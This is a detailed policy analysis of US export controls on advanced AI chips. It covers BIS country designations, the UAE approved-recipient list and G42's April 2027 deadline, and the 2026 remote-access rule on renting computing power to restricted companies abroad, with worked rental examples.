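Risk is hard to measure. If one country imports 100,000 chips and loses 2,000, while another imports 5,000 and loses 1,000, the first has lost more chips, but a chip sent to the second is ten times as likely to disappear. BIS's phrase "higher-than-normal risk" suggests a rate, whereas the import rankings better reflect totals. Known losses also depend on how hard anyone looks for them. Singapore's prosecutions add to its public record of diversion, while a country that never investigates may have no record. If BIS relied heavily on known cases,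 it would discourage the enforcement it wants. Records also cover only past diversion, so smugglers can move to other countries before BIS updates the list.

To move up under this principle, a designated country would have to show that diversion had fallen, which is difficult without a published starting figure. BIS could provide one by stating how many chips it had traced to illegal resale in that country, or at least the share of its inspections there that could not find the chips. It might have to withhold details of open cases, but a total would reveal little to smugglers.

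A third principle is to reward governments that adopt equivalent controls. BIS already does this for some foreign-made chipmaking machines. According to eCFR, an exporter abroad needs no US license for these machines if it is not a restricted company and its country lists the same items and applies the same license review policy. Companies can ask BIS whether a country qualifies. This exclusion works well for machines because few countries make them, and Japan and the Netherlands already had agencies able to run the controls.

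An equivalent law for AI chips would have to prevent their re-export to China without permission. Malaysia has moved in this direction. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centers would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use helps verify reported chip numbers, because a site that reports 10,000 H100s but draws only enough electricity for 2,000 is probably not running the rest.

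This principle makes it clearest what a government must do to seek a change in status. It can pass a law, hire inspectors and apply, without having to become an ally or prove that smuggling has stopped. But the principle favors countries with capable bureaucracies, and governments that trade heavily with China would have to enforce an American policy in their own name. A law may also go unenforced. The exclusion for chipmaking machines depends on what a country lists and how it reviews applications, but a country could match the United States on both and still catch no violators. Controls on re-exports would also not affect rented computing power, since the chips stay where they are.

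The criteria for reviewing applications from the five already include the strength of a country's controls and its cooperation with BIS, so Malaysia's measures may help individual Malaysian buyers, but they do not change Malaysia's status. BIS could offer a presumption of approval to any of the five that requires permits for re-exports, shares its import records and lets American officials inspect sites. Malaysia would then be treated like Kazakhstan, and the other four governments would know how to get the same treatment.

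## Approving companies and partner governments

The country groups treat all buyers in a country alike, apart from restricted companies. BIS can also approve particular buyers because of who owns them or what their government has promised. The AI Diffusion Rule did this through validated end user programs with published security standards. Since their repeal, BIS has relied mainly on an exemption for American companies in the five designated countries and a list of approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates, which it published on 14 July 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler told Congress the same day that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

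### American companies in the five designated countries

A supplier can send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary therefore qualifies, but a Malaysian phone company does not.

In return, the supplier must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the next month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A supplier that delivered servers in Jakarta on Monday 30 November had to report them the next day. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report must contain:

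- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the control number, product name and stock number
- the TPP, quantity and date

These reports let BIS add up the computing power that American companies install in each country. It had no comparable record of chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia when those sales needed no license. But the reports cover lawful deliveries, so they would not show if someone later removed a server.

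The exemption lifts only the license requirement for the five countries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), other export controls still apply, including the new control on remote access. An American cloud company in Malaysia needs a license to equip a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. BIS thus trusts American owners to keep their chips from being resold, but still restricts which customers they can serve. The firm also reports that President Trump has commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

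### The approved list for the UAE

Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) shows that BIS extended the license requirement to D:4 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, in October 2023. BIS presumed approval, but the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that licenses could take months and were often late.

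In July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4, the groups for chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, to A:5, the group for America's closest export control partners. BIS kept the license requirement for the stronger chips by relying on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it was declining to enforce almost everywhere else. When BIS deleted that requirement in November, it named the UAE separately in the regulations.

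Supplement No. 8 is a new list in the EAR of who is exempt. It also covers Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception for sensitive goods such as satellites and some military items.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a license? | Strategic Trade Authorization? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
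| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and other companies | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list |

An American cloud company outside the eight, such as CoreWeave, can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license but needs a license or a place on the UAE list to do so in Abu Dhabi. Law firms describe the exemption in the five countries as covering an American recipient or an American end user, but in the UAE the recipient and every end user must be on the list, according to a memorandum by the law firm Skadden on Conventus Law.

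That condition is hard to apply to cloud computing because Core42 sells computing power to customers who are not on the list. If each of them counted as an end user, the approval would be nearly useless to a cloud company. If none of them did, an unapproved Emirati company could rent an entire data center. In its November rule, BIS treated a restricted company as an end user if it took more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS could use the same test in the UAE, but the July rule does not include a test.

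Morgan Lewis points out that MGX's treatment appears only in BIS's introduction to the rule, so its suppliers still need a license for each transaction. The presumption of approval now applies to the whole UAE, which has removed much of MGX's advantage over other Emirati buyers.

Any other company in the UAE can apply to BIS to join the list. The commerce secretary, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser, must decide within 30 days, and BIS must tell the applicant within five days of the decision. BIS considers the applicant's record and ability to comply, along with American security and foreign policy interests. But Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that BIS had not explained what an application should contain. The AI Diffusion Rule set the same 30-day deadline for decisions on universal status, but it told applicants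 which guards, cybersecurity measures and audits they needed.

### What G42 must do by April 2027

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's leading AI company. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply for renewed approval if they had not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS did not define the term.

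EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how the companies could meet it. It raises three possibilities: registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to American owners, or putting sensitive parts of the business under American control with a separate board. Registration alone would be cheap and leave the same people in charge. It would also fail the test BIS uses for restricted companies, which is based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. If BIS applied that test to G42, the company would probably need an American parent.

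G42 held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report that CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* summarizes. Microsoft already has a $1.5 billion minority stake and a board seat. According to EnterpriseAM, Emirati leaders built G42 to show that a Gulf company could compete at the frontier of AI, so selling control would secure the chips but weaken that claim.

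The condition that the companies become American appears only in BIS's introduction. Under the regulation itself, the approval expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, even if the companies have found American owners by then. If they have not, they can still apply like any other company in the UAE. The deadline therefore gives the Commerce Department a chance to renegotiate, and the outcome depends on what the department wants in April.

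Its bargaining power may be weaker than it looks, because G42 would keep any chips it received before the expiry. The July rule also put no limit on how many chips G42 could buy in the meantime. The company therefore has good reason to take delivery of as many as it can before April, limited mainly by its money, its electricity supply and Nvidia's production.

### Chips, investment and security in the Gulf agreements

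In May 2025, within days of BIS announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt group of data centers in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive said later that year that 10 gigawatts corresponded to four or five million GPUs. At that ratio, the first gigawatt would hold at least 400,000. If those were GB300s, they would total about 21.6 billion TPP, about 27 times the rule's default allocation for a middle-group country such as the UAE.

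In exchange, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, which required American companies with universal status to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, the promise aims to keep computing power abroad from outgrowing computing power in the United States. But it is much looser, because even buying a minority stake in a Texas data center is a way of investing in one. MGX had already backed Stargate, a large American data center project, before the agreement. If such projects count, the promise may bring in little new money. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

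Reuters reported in May 2025 that the preliminary terms would allow the UAE 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Actual licenses came more slowly. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which is about 300 million TPP if Microsoft based the comparison on TPP. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or 1.89 billion TPP. That is more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's default allocation for a whole country, but about a third of what G42 had reportedly expected each year. The first Nvidia shipments under the UAE agreement were not announced until May 2026, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs,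 2026).

The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approvals but did not publish their full terms. Combs describes an assurance agreement between the US and Emirati governments and a "regulated technology environment", Core42's term for the controlled conditions in which it keeps American technology. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies had already built physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion systems to meet the terms of earlier approvals. The firm expects these systems to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. If so, those companies will have to meet standards that have not been fully published.

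Saudi Arabia has made similar investment promises. In May 2025 the White House said that the Saudi company DataVolt planned to invest $20 billion in American data centers and energy infrastructure, and the two governments signed an AI partnership in November. But BIS did not include Saudi Arabia in the July 2026 rule. Suppliers to Humain therefore still need licenses, unlike suppliers to G42, though their applications have a presumption of approval.

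Both countries offered investment, so it cannot explain the difference. The Hindustan Times article points to the war with Iran, in which the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. An American official said this showed the UAE was a reliable ally. In the rule, BIS cites the UAE's military cooperation, export controls and investment. Emirati officials had also pointed to India, which received better export treatment after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE received the same title in 2024.

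### The American AI Exports Program

The administration negotiated the Gulf agreements separately with two governments. It also has a general program for promoting American AI abroad, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created with Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. The program supports "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and cloud services with data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or education.

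A group of companies applies by answering a call for proposals from the Commerce Department. Under the order, the group must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and say what federal support it wants. The commerce secretary chooses packages in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. Selected groups can then seek support such as federal loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance.

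Under the order, a country takes part either through a package that a group of companies proposes for it or through a partnership that the State Department arranges. The order does not set up an application process for foreign governments. The Commerce Department is also setting up a National SI Center as the main gateway for American AI exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

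Packages selected for the program must still comply with export controls, including any license requirements. Suppose a selected group wants to provide AI services to a Thai ministry. If the ministry buys the GPUs, the supplier needs a license, and its application is reviewed case by case. If an American member of the group owns the GPUs and rents computing power to the ministry, the supplier needs no license and only has to file monthly reports. The program promotes American technology and the exemption favors American ownership, so together they encourage foreign governments to rent computing power rather than buy chips.

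### What each test shows about diversion

American ownership indicates which companies the US government can punish. A company with its headquarters and most of its assets in the United States has much more to lose from illegally reselling chips than a new trading company in Johor, and American investigators can demand its records. An ownership test is also easy to administer, because the owner of a large cloud company is usually public knowledge.

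But ownership does not show that a company handles its chips carefully. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, in The Straits Times, reports that Super Micro, an American server supplier, is part of Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations over server purchases and is also under scrutiny in the United States. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but even an innocent supplier can lose track of its servers. The ownership test is even weaker for small companies, since a smuggler could open an American head office and buy chips for a Malaysian subsidiary. BIS would see the supposed parent's name in the monthly report, but only after the chips had arrived.

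Security audits provide better evidence about the chips themselves. An outside assessor can count them, check who has access to the building and compare the company's records with what is in the racks. The repealed validated end user programs required a yearly assessment of this kind, which would have applied equally to American and Emirati companies. An assessor can still miss what happens between visits, and learns little about a cloud company's customers without checking them too. Audits are also expensive for a university or a small company.

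Government assurances matter because a company cannot search a warehouse or prosecute a smuggler. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and considers the country's control system effective. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the July rule as recognizing the UAE as a trusted part of the American supply chain. Greenberg Traurig also welcomed the rule but warns of significant risks of export control and sanctions evasion in the UAE. These assessments are compatible because a government can cooperate sincerely and still miss much of what passes through a large trading hub.

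Some assurances are easier to check than others. A Republican senator's letter to the commerce secretary proposed helping Malaysia screen foreign investment and the true owners of new data center companies, and speeding up customs clearance for chips with technology to prevent diversion (Cotton, 2025). BIS could check whether Malaysia had created the screening program and how many companies it had rejected, which would tell it more than a general promise to prevent smuggling.

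Investment in the United States is the weakest evidence that a government will prevent diversion. A government that has invested hundreds of billions of dollars has something to lose if it allows diversion, but this deters it only if Washington is willing to damage the relationship. Large investments also give American officials a reason not to scrutinize their partners too closely. The reported investment clause in the early 2026 draft had the same problem, since it would have applied to the largest orders, where BIS most needs to know what happens to the chips.

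G42's record offers better evidence. In 2024 the company gave up Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape. These were costly steps that outsiders could partly verify, and they reduced two plausible reasons for distrust, but they do not settle concerns about G42's customers. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that the UAE could rent its computing power to China. When the July rule appeared, BIS's authority to require a license for such rentals was disputed. Since November, G42 has needed a license for them above 12 million TPP, because being on the approved list does not exempt a company from end-use controls.

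### Speed and leverage against favoritism and exclusion

Approving companies by name is faster than licensing every shipment, and a developer that has already paid for land, power and cooling loses money each month it waits for chips. BIS estimated that the July rule would save exporters only about 50 applications a year and $950 in paperwork, but industry analysts thought the access itself could be worth billions of dollars. Approval by name also lets BIS concentrate on less familiar buyers, and the United States can withdraw it if a partner breaks its promises.

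The same discretion makes favoritism hard to rule out. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for a 49 percent stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started, according to the Hindustan Times article. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies any conflict. Other explanations for the July rule include the war with Iran and an Emirati campaign for chips that began under President Biden, so the investment does not prove that the administration sold access. But BIS published no assessment of G42 against a common standard, so we cannot tell from the rule whether another company with the same safeguards would have received the same approval.

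The exemption for American companies is harder to justify than approving companies by name, because it excludes local companies without looking at how they operate. The Straits Times describes a two-tier environment in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, said the rule would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including telecom companies, research institutes and government AI projects. It would have less effect on those who rent from an American cloud provider. Hendrichs expected new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and said lenders would hold back money until developers could tell them when chips would arrive.

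Singapore has offered several of the assurances that BIS says it values. The government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore tracks how data centers there use advanced chips and could help American officials carry out checks (Head Topics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). American officials had already inspected Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, in June 2025. But cooperation has been uneven on both sides. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help Singapore's own investigations despite repeated requests.

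On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and Kessler met and agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" for users in Singapore. The general validated end user program survived the repeal, but BIS has used it mainly for sites in China and India. A list like Supplement No. 8 would suit Singapore better. BIS could add a Singapore telecom company or university after an independent audit and require monthly reports like those it requires from American companies. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf and strategic partners. Unless BIS publishes what applicants must prove, each new government would have to negotiate its own terms, and those with the most to invest would probably get the best ones.

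## The control on rented computing power

The companies that BIS approved in the UAE, and the American companies it exempted in the five designated countries, must still comply with section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added on 19 November 2026 as the main part of the Remote Access Rule. Earlier controls depended on who received a chip. Under section 744.24, a supplier may need a license because of who will use the chip over a network, even if the data center's owner is beyond suspicion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes BIS as treating remote access as a form of diversion that raises the same concerns as shipping the chips to China.

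BIS wants to keep restricted companies from using rented chips to train or run models that could help them develop weapons, spy on or disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. It presents the control as an extension of the headquarters test, which already restricts what these companies can buy.

### When a supplier needs a license

An export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country needs a license under section 744.24 if all of these are true:

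- The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology.
- It is going to a data center outside the United States.
- The data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies, either by itself or together with linked data centers.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time, which includes awareness of a high probability.

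The first condition covers more than chips. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists 18 control numbers. They include both classes of 3A090 chip, computers built around them, and equipment that contains such chips but appears elsewhere on the control list, for example because of its encryption features. The 18 also include some software, so a supplier may need a license for a program as well as a server. BIS left out high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor.

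A manufacturer cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign product. Holland & Knight explains that a reexporter cannot use the EAR's usual allowance for products with a small share of US parts if it has reason to know that someone will use the product in a way section 744.24 restricts. For example, a German company that installs Nvidia GPUs in its own servers must ask the same questions about its customers as Nvidia does.

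No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case, according to National Law Review. BIS is therefore more open to renting than to buying. If a Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary wants to buy 800 of Nvidia's B200 chips, BIS presumes denial, but if it wants to rent the same number from a Norwegian data center, BIS considers the application on its merits. This makes some sense because a data center can cut off a tenant, while chips are hard to recover from an owner. During the contract, though, the tenant can train the same models as an owner could.

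### One restricted customer or all of them together

It is still unclear whether a data center has to add up the computing power it rents to all its restricted customers. If a site in Oslo rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, it provides 14.2 million TPP in total but 4.7 million to each.

BIS's introduction to the rule uses both "an entity" and "companies", so law firms disagree about whether the threshold applies to each restricted company or to all of them combined. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that all restricted companies receive, while Katten describes the threshold as more than 12 million TPP for a single company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote on 27 November that the rule does not clearly resolve the question, and Morrison Foerster suggests that industry raise it in comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

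Counting restricted customers together toward the threshold is easier to enforce, because a restricted company could otherwise divide a large order among several customers that seem unrelated, and BIS would have to prove the connection. Counting them separately fits the rule's purpose better, because BIS chose the threshold as a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, and unrelated companies would not normally pool their chips to build one. The question remains open, but the safer choice for an operator is to add its restricted customers together. If it counts them separately and BIS disagrees, it will have broken the law by not getting a license.

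### Linked data centers

BIS also counts access across linked data centers, because a provider could otherwise easily get around a limit on single buildings by renting a customer 400 H100s in one and 400 in another. It defines linked data centers as sites connected by networking infrastructure that lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The connection can be physical, such as a dedicated cable between two neighboring buildings, or purely digital.

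The definition could cover a large part of the cloud industry, since big providers connect their sites so that customers can move work between them. If a provider runs its Frankfurt and Tokyo sites as one pool, a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in each has access to 12.7 million TPP, and the provider needs a license. If the two sites share only a billing system and a brand name, they are probably not linked.

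Many arrangements fall between these extremes. A provider might store backup copies of customers' data at a second site but never share processing work between the two. BIS joined the three functions with "and", which suggests that sites must do all three to count as linked. Katten's summary uses "or", which would make the backup arrangement enough. The phrase "as a unified whole" favors the narrower reading, because a backup site does not normally act as part of the same computer.

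BIS's definition of linked data centers depends on how sites work together, not on who owns them. Two companies that pool their chips through a shared marketplace could therefore have linked data centers, while one company could own two sites that are not linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers. A provider could do this for a good reason, such as keeping clear records, but it could also use separation to give one customer 700 H100s at each of several sites. It is less clear whether sites count as linked if the provider keeps them apart but the customer connects its two rented clusters itself.

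### Customers who work for someone else

A restricted company can also benefit from chips that it never rents. In its introduction to the rule, BIS explains that access "for" a restricted company includes access by an unrestricted customer that is doing one of three things:

- training AI models for a restricted company
- participating in the training of such models
- providing AI models to a restricted company

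If an Indian contractor rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Shanghai bank, the data center needs a license, just as it would if the bank rented the chips directly. Otherwise, any restricted company could avoid the requirement by hiring a contractor to rent the chips.

The third is much broader. Suppose the Indian company trains a customer service model for its own purposes, runs it on 1,000 H100s, and sells access to 500 businesses, one of which is a Chinese airline. The Indian company is arguably providing a model to a restricted company. BIS could count all 1,000 chips, which would put the data center over the threshold, or only the small share that handles the airline's requests. Counting only that share makes more sense, since the airline doesn't use the other chips. But the data center's operator cannot see how the Indian company divides its capacity, so it would have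 to rely on the Indian company's figures.

The meaning of "providing" a model is also uncertain. Handing over the weights is the clearest example, because the recipient can then run the model anywhere. Selling a model's answers over the internet gives the buyer less, while publishing an open model gives it to everyone, including restricted companies. If publication counted, a company that rented chips in Norway to a French developer for training an open model would need a license. BIS probably did not intend this, since the same rule deleted the control on model weights, and even that control had exempted open models.

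The AI Diffusion Rule's conditions on renting computing power mainly concerned training above 10^26 operations. The new control has no minimum model size, so a data center's lawyers have to ask about smaller commercial models as well as frontier ones.

### What a supplier has to find out

To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier has to collect information about how the data center screens its customers and be able to give it to BIS. According to National Law Review, BIS also expects the parties to keep records of this. A server maker therefore has to know something about the data center's customers, even though it has no contract with them.

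The data center must check whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country. This is wider than the test for a restricted company, which looks only at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Dutch start-up with a 10 percent investor in Beijing is not a restricted company, but the check should reveal the investor. BIS explained that companies might otherwise escape the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. For example, a Shenzhen parent could move its AI division into a new Singapore company while keeping the right to appoint its directors.

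BIS's phrase "ultimate parent" contains no minimum percentage, and owning 10 percent of a company is different from controlling it. Holland & Knight thinks BIS reads the phrase expansively, taking account of control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the license requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled by people in D:5 countries. Under the more cautious interpretation, a minority stake is a reason to ask more questions, and control from Shenzhen probably makes the company restricted. A supplier that checks only the registered office's address therefore runs a real risk.

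Lawyers also differ over how much detail the supplier needs. Legal 500's *Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* says the supplier should confirm that the data center checks its customers' ownership. Jones Day writes that the supplier has to ask whether the customers are restricted. A data center could meet the first standard by describing its screening process, but would have to disclose the results to meet the second. BIS expects information "regarding" the checks, which could mean the process or the results.

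If a data center declines or is unable to provide enough information to verify compliance, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier must then resolve the red flag or get a license before it ships. It might resolve the red flag by showing that the whole site has only 300 H100s and no links to other sites, since the data center then could not exceed the threshold whoever its customers were.

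BIS's May 2025 guidance had already suggested that refusing to give assurances could be a warning sign. The new presumption is stronger because the supplier has to overcome it. BIS would ordinarily need evidence that the supplier knew or ignored the facts, but a missing answer is enough to raise the presumption.

A supplier that ships without a license must also notify the buyer. According to Jones Day, the supplier must tell the buyer that a license will be necessary if the chips later provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. National Law Review adds that the supplier must tell the buyer to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The notice is easy to give, and it makes it difficult for a foreign data center to argue later that it did not know about an American rule on renting out its own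 equipment.

### When the use changes after delivery

Unlike most export controls, Section 744.24 continues to apply after the goods arrive, because switching them to a restricted use counts as a transfer within the country and needs its own license.

Suppose the Portuguese data center bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve European banks. In 2027 it loses a large customer and offers to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese company. It needs a license before the rental begins. WilmerHale notes that this requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator who had no part in importing it.

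The use can also change without any decision by the data center's operator. If a Shenzhen company buys a Dutch start-up that already rents 900 H100s, the operator is then providing 14.2 million TPP to a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information or protection they need. A careful operator would now require customers to announce changes of ownership in advance, and would reserve the right to reduce or suspend service until it has a license.

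It is less certain how closely the original supplier has to monitor the site. According to BIS's introduction, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get the license. Legal 500's *Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, though, finds a continuing duty to monitor, under which a party that learns of a change may have to notify BIS. In practice, a supplier with nothing more to sell to the site probably has little to do, but one that wants to deliver another server has to ask again, because its knowledge on the day of that delivery is what counts.

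### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centers were already renting large numbers of chips to restricted companies when BIS published the rule, and their existing contracts are not exempt. A data center that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before publication and continues to do so must obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

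Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have received the license by then, not just applied for it. A&O Shearman refers to a 90-day window for license applications, which sounds more lenient, but the rule's wording supports the stricter interpretation. Operators can file promptly but cannot control how long BIS takes. An operator still waiting on 17 February would have to either interrupt service or continue without a license and hope that BIS does not enforce the deadline.

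BIS did not define "significant volume." WilmerHale and A&O Shearman both think it probably means more than 12 million TPP, the only number in the control. WilmerHale points out that BIS also did not identify the prohibition that the license would lift. An operator that has rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company since 2025 has not changed its use of the chips, so it is hard to describe the rental as a new transfer. For that reason, BIS may have written the provision as a threat of future restrictions.

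The threat of losing access to American chips is effective against operators that plan to grow. Each generation of chips is much faster than the last, so a commercial data center that could no longer buy new ones would soon lose customers. The threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants and intends to run them until they wear out.

The 90-day transition also depends on when the service started. A data center that signed a contract on 10 November but did not give the customer access until December was probably not "providing" computing power before publication. If so, it could not use the transition and needed a license before it turned the service on.

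BIS can also require a license where the general conditions do not, by informing a supplier, in a letter or through an amendment to the EAR, that specified items present an unacceptable risk of being put to a restricted data center use. The supplier then needs a license regardless of what it knows about its customers. BIS could use this power against a data center that rents 700 H100s to one Chinese company and seems to be coordinating with a second provider that does the same. This helps BIS address evasion that the published threshold misses, but a supplier that receives a letter will often be unable to see the evidence behind it.

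### Why recommendation systems are exempt

Online retailers and social media companies use large numbers of GPUs to choose which products and posts to show each user. BIS exempted this work because it believes the work does not pose the same threat to national security. According to WilmerHale, the exemption covers a "commercial recommender system", a tool built and used only to choose or order the commercial items that users see. The tool can base its choices on users' behavior, their purchases, or the characteristics of the items.

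The definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. BIS's stated fears help explain why. A model that writes shoe advertisements can, with little change, write deceptive messages, and one that writes software for an online shop may also be able to write software for an attack. A system that ranks 10,000 shoes by likely appeal has no comparable use, because it only lists existing products.

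Some newer recommendation systems use the same kind of neural network as a chatbot and predict the next item a user will want much as a chatbot predicts the next word. They probably still qualify if they can only pick from an existing catalog. A shopping assistant that uses the same predictions to write a paragraph about each product does not qualify.

BIS's argument is also weaker for social media than for shops. Disinformation is one of the dangers BIS cites, and a system that decides which posts millions of people see could spread it without generating any content. BIS limits the exemption to "commercial" products, services and content, but a video app's feed mixes entertainment, advertising and politics.

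To use the exemption, the supplier has to file a report with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has posted filing instructions on its website and warns that they may change. The report identifies who claims to be running a recommendation system and where. It does not prove what the chips are doing, and a customer can switch a rented GPU from ranking videos to training a language model without moving any hardware. The data center would need a contract that forbids this and a way to detect it, such as monitoring how the chips communicate, since training a large model usually keeps many of them exchanging data for days or weeks.

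### Four rentals

An American cloud company that owns 2,000 H100s in Malaysia rents 500 of them to a Chinese software firm. The supplier did not need a license to ship the chips to Malaysia, because their owner is American and the supplier files monthly reports. Section 744.24 does not require a license for the rental either, since 500 H100s amount to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But if BIS adds together the chips rented by restricted customers, renting another 258 H100s to a second Chinese customer would put the site over the threshold. The rental could also require a license if the company had only 900 H100s there, because the software firm would be using more than half of them, and BIS interprets its 2023 rule as requiring a license in that case.

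If the Chinese firm instead rents 800 H100s, which total 12.7 million TPP, the cloud company needs a license before the rental starts, even though it is American-owned. If the rental began before the rule was published, the company has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license. It could also reduce the contract to 757 chips, which would put the customer just under the threshold.

The rental also affects the company's other customers, because the control applies to items destined for the data center, whichever customer they will serve. A supplier that knows about the 800-chip contract therefore needs a license to deliver a new server, even if the cloud company wants it for a Malaysian hospital. One contract slightly over the threshold could delay every expansion of the site. Many providers may decide to avoid this by renting out 43 fewer chips.

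In the third case, a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s from the same cloud company and uses them only to recommend products to shoppers. The chips total 31.7 million TPP, well over the threshold, but the exemption applies once the supplier has filed its report. If the retailer starts using 50 of the chips to write product descriptions, the system is no longer used exclusively for recommendations, and the cloud company risks losing the exemption for all 2,000.

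It is unclear what happens if the cloud company also rents 100 H100s to a different Chinese customer for ordinary AI work. WilmerHale says the exemption applies when a data center provides computing power only for a recommender system. On a literal reading, the second contract would end the exemption, although 100 chips alone would be far below the threshold. It would be more sensible to leave the recommendation work out of the total and count only the 100 chips. Because the exemption belongs to section 744.24, a retailer that uses more than half of a data center might still raise the question of a license under the 2023 rule.

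In the fourth case, a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in a Virginia data center. The chips total 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold, but Section 744.24 does not require a license. National Law Review explains that the section applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips installed in Virginia have undergone none of these. BIS's text also refers repeatedly to foreign data centers. The American cloud company in the second case could therefore avoid the license requirement by moving its customer's 800-chip contract from Malaysia to Virginia.

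### Data centers inside the United States

BIS's press release describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls. That explains why the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, but a model trained in Virginia is as useful to a foreign military as one trained in Malaysia.

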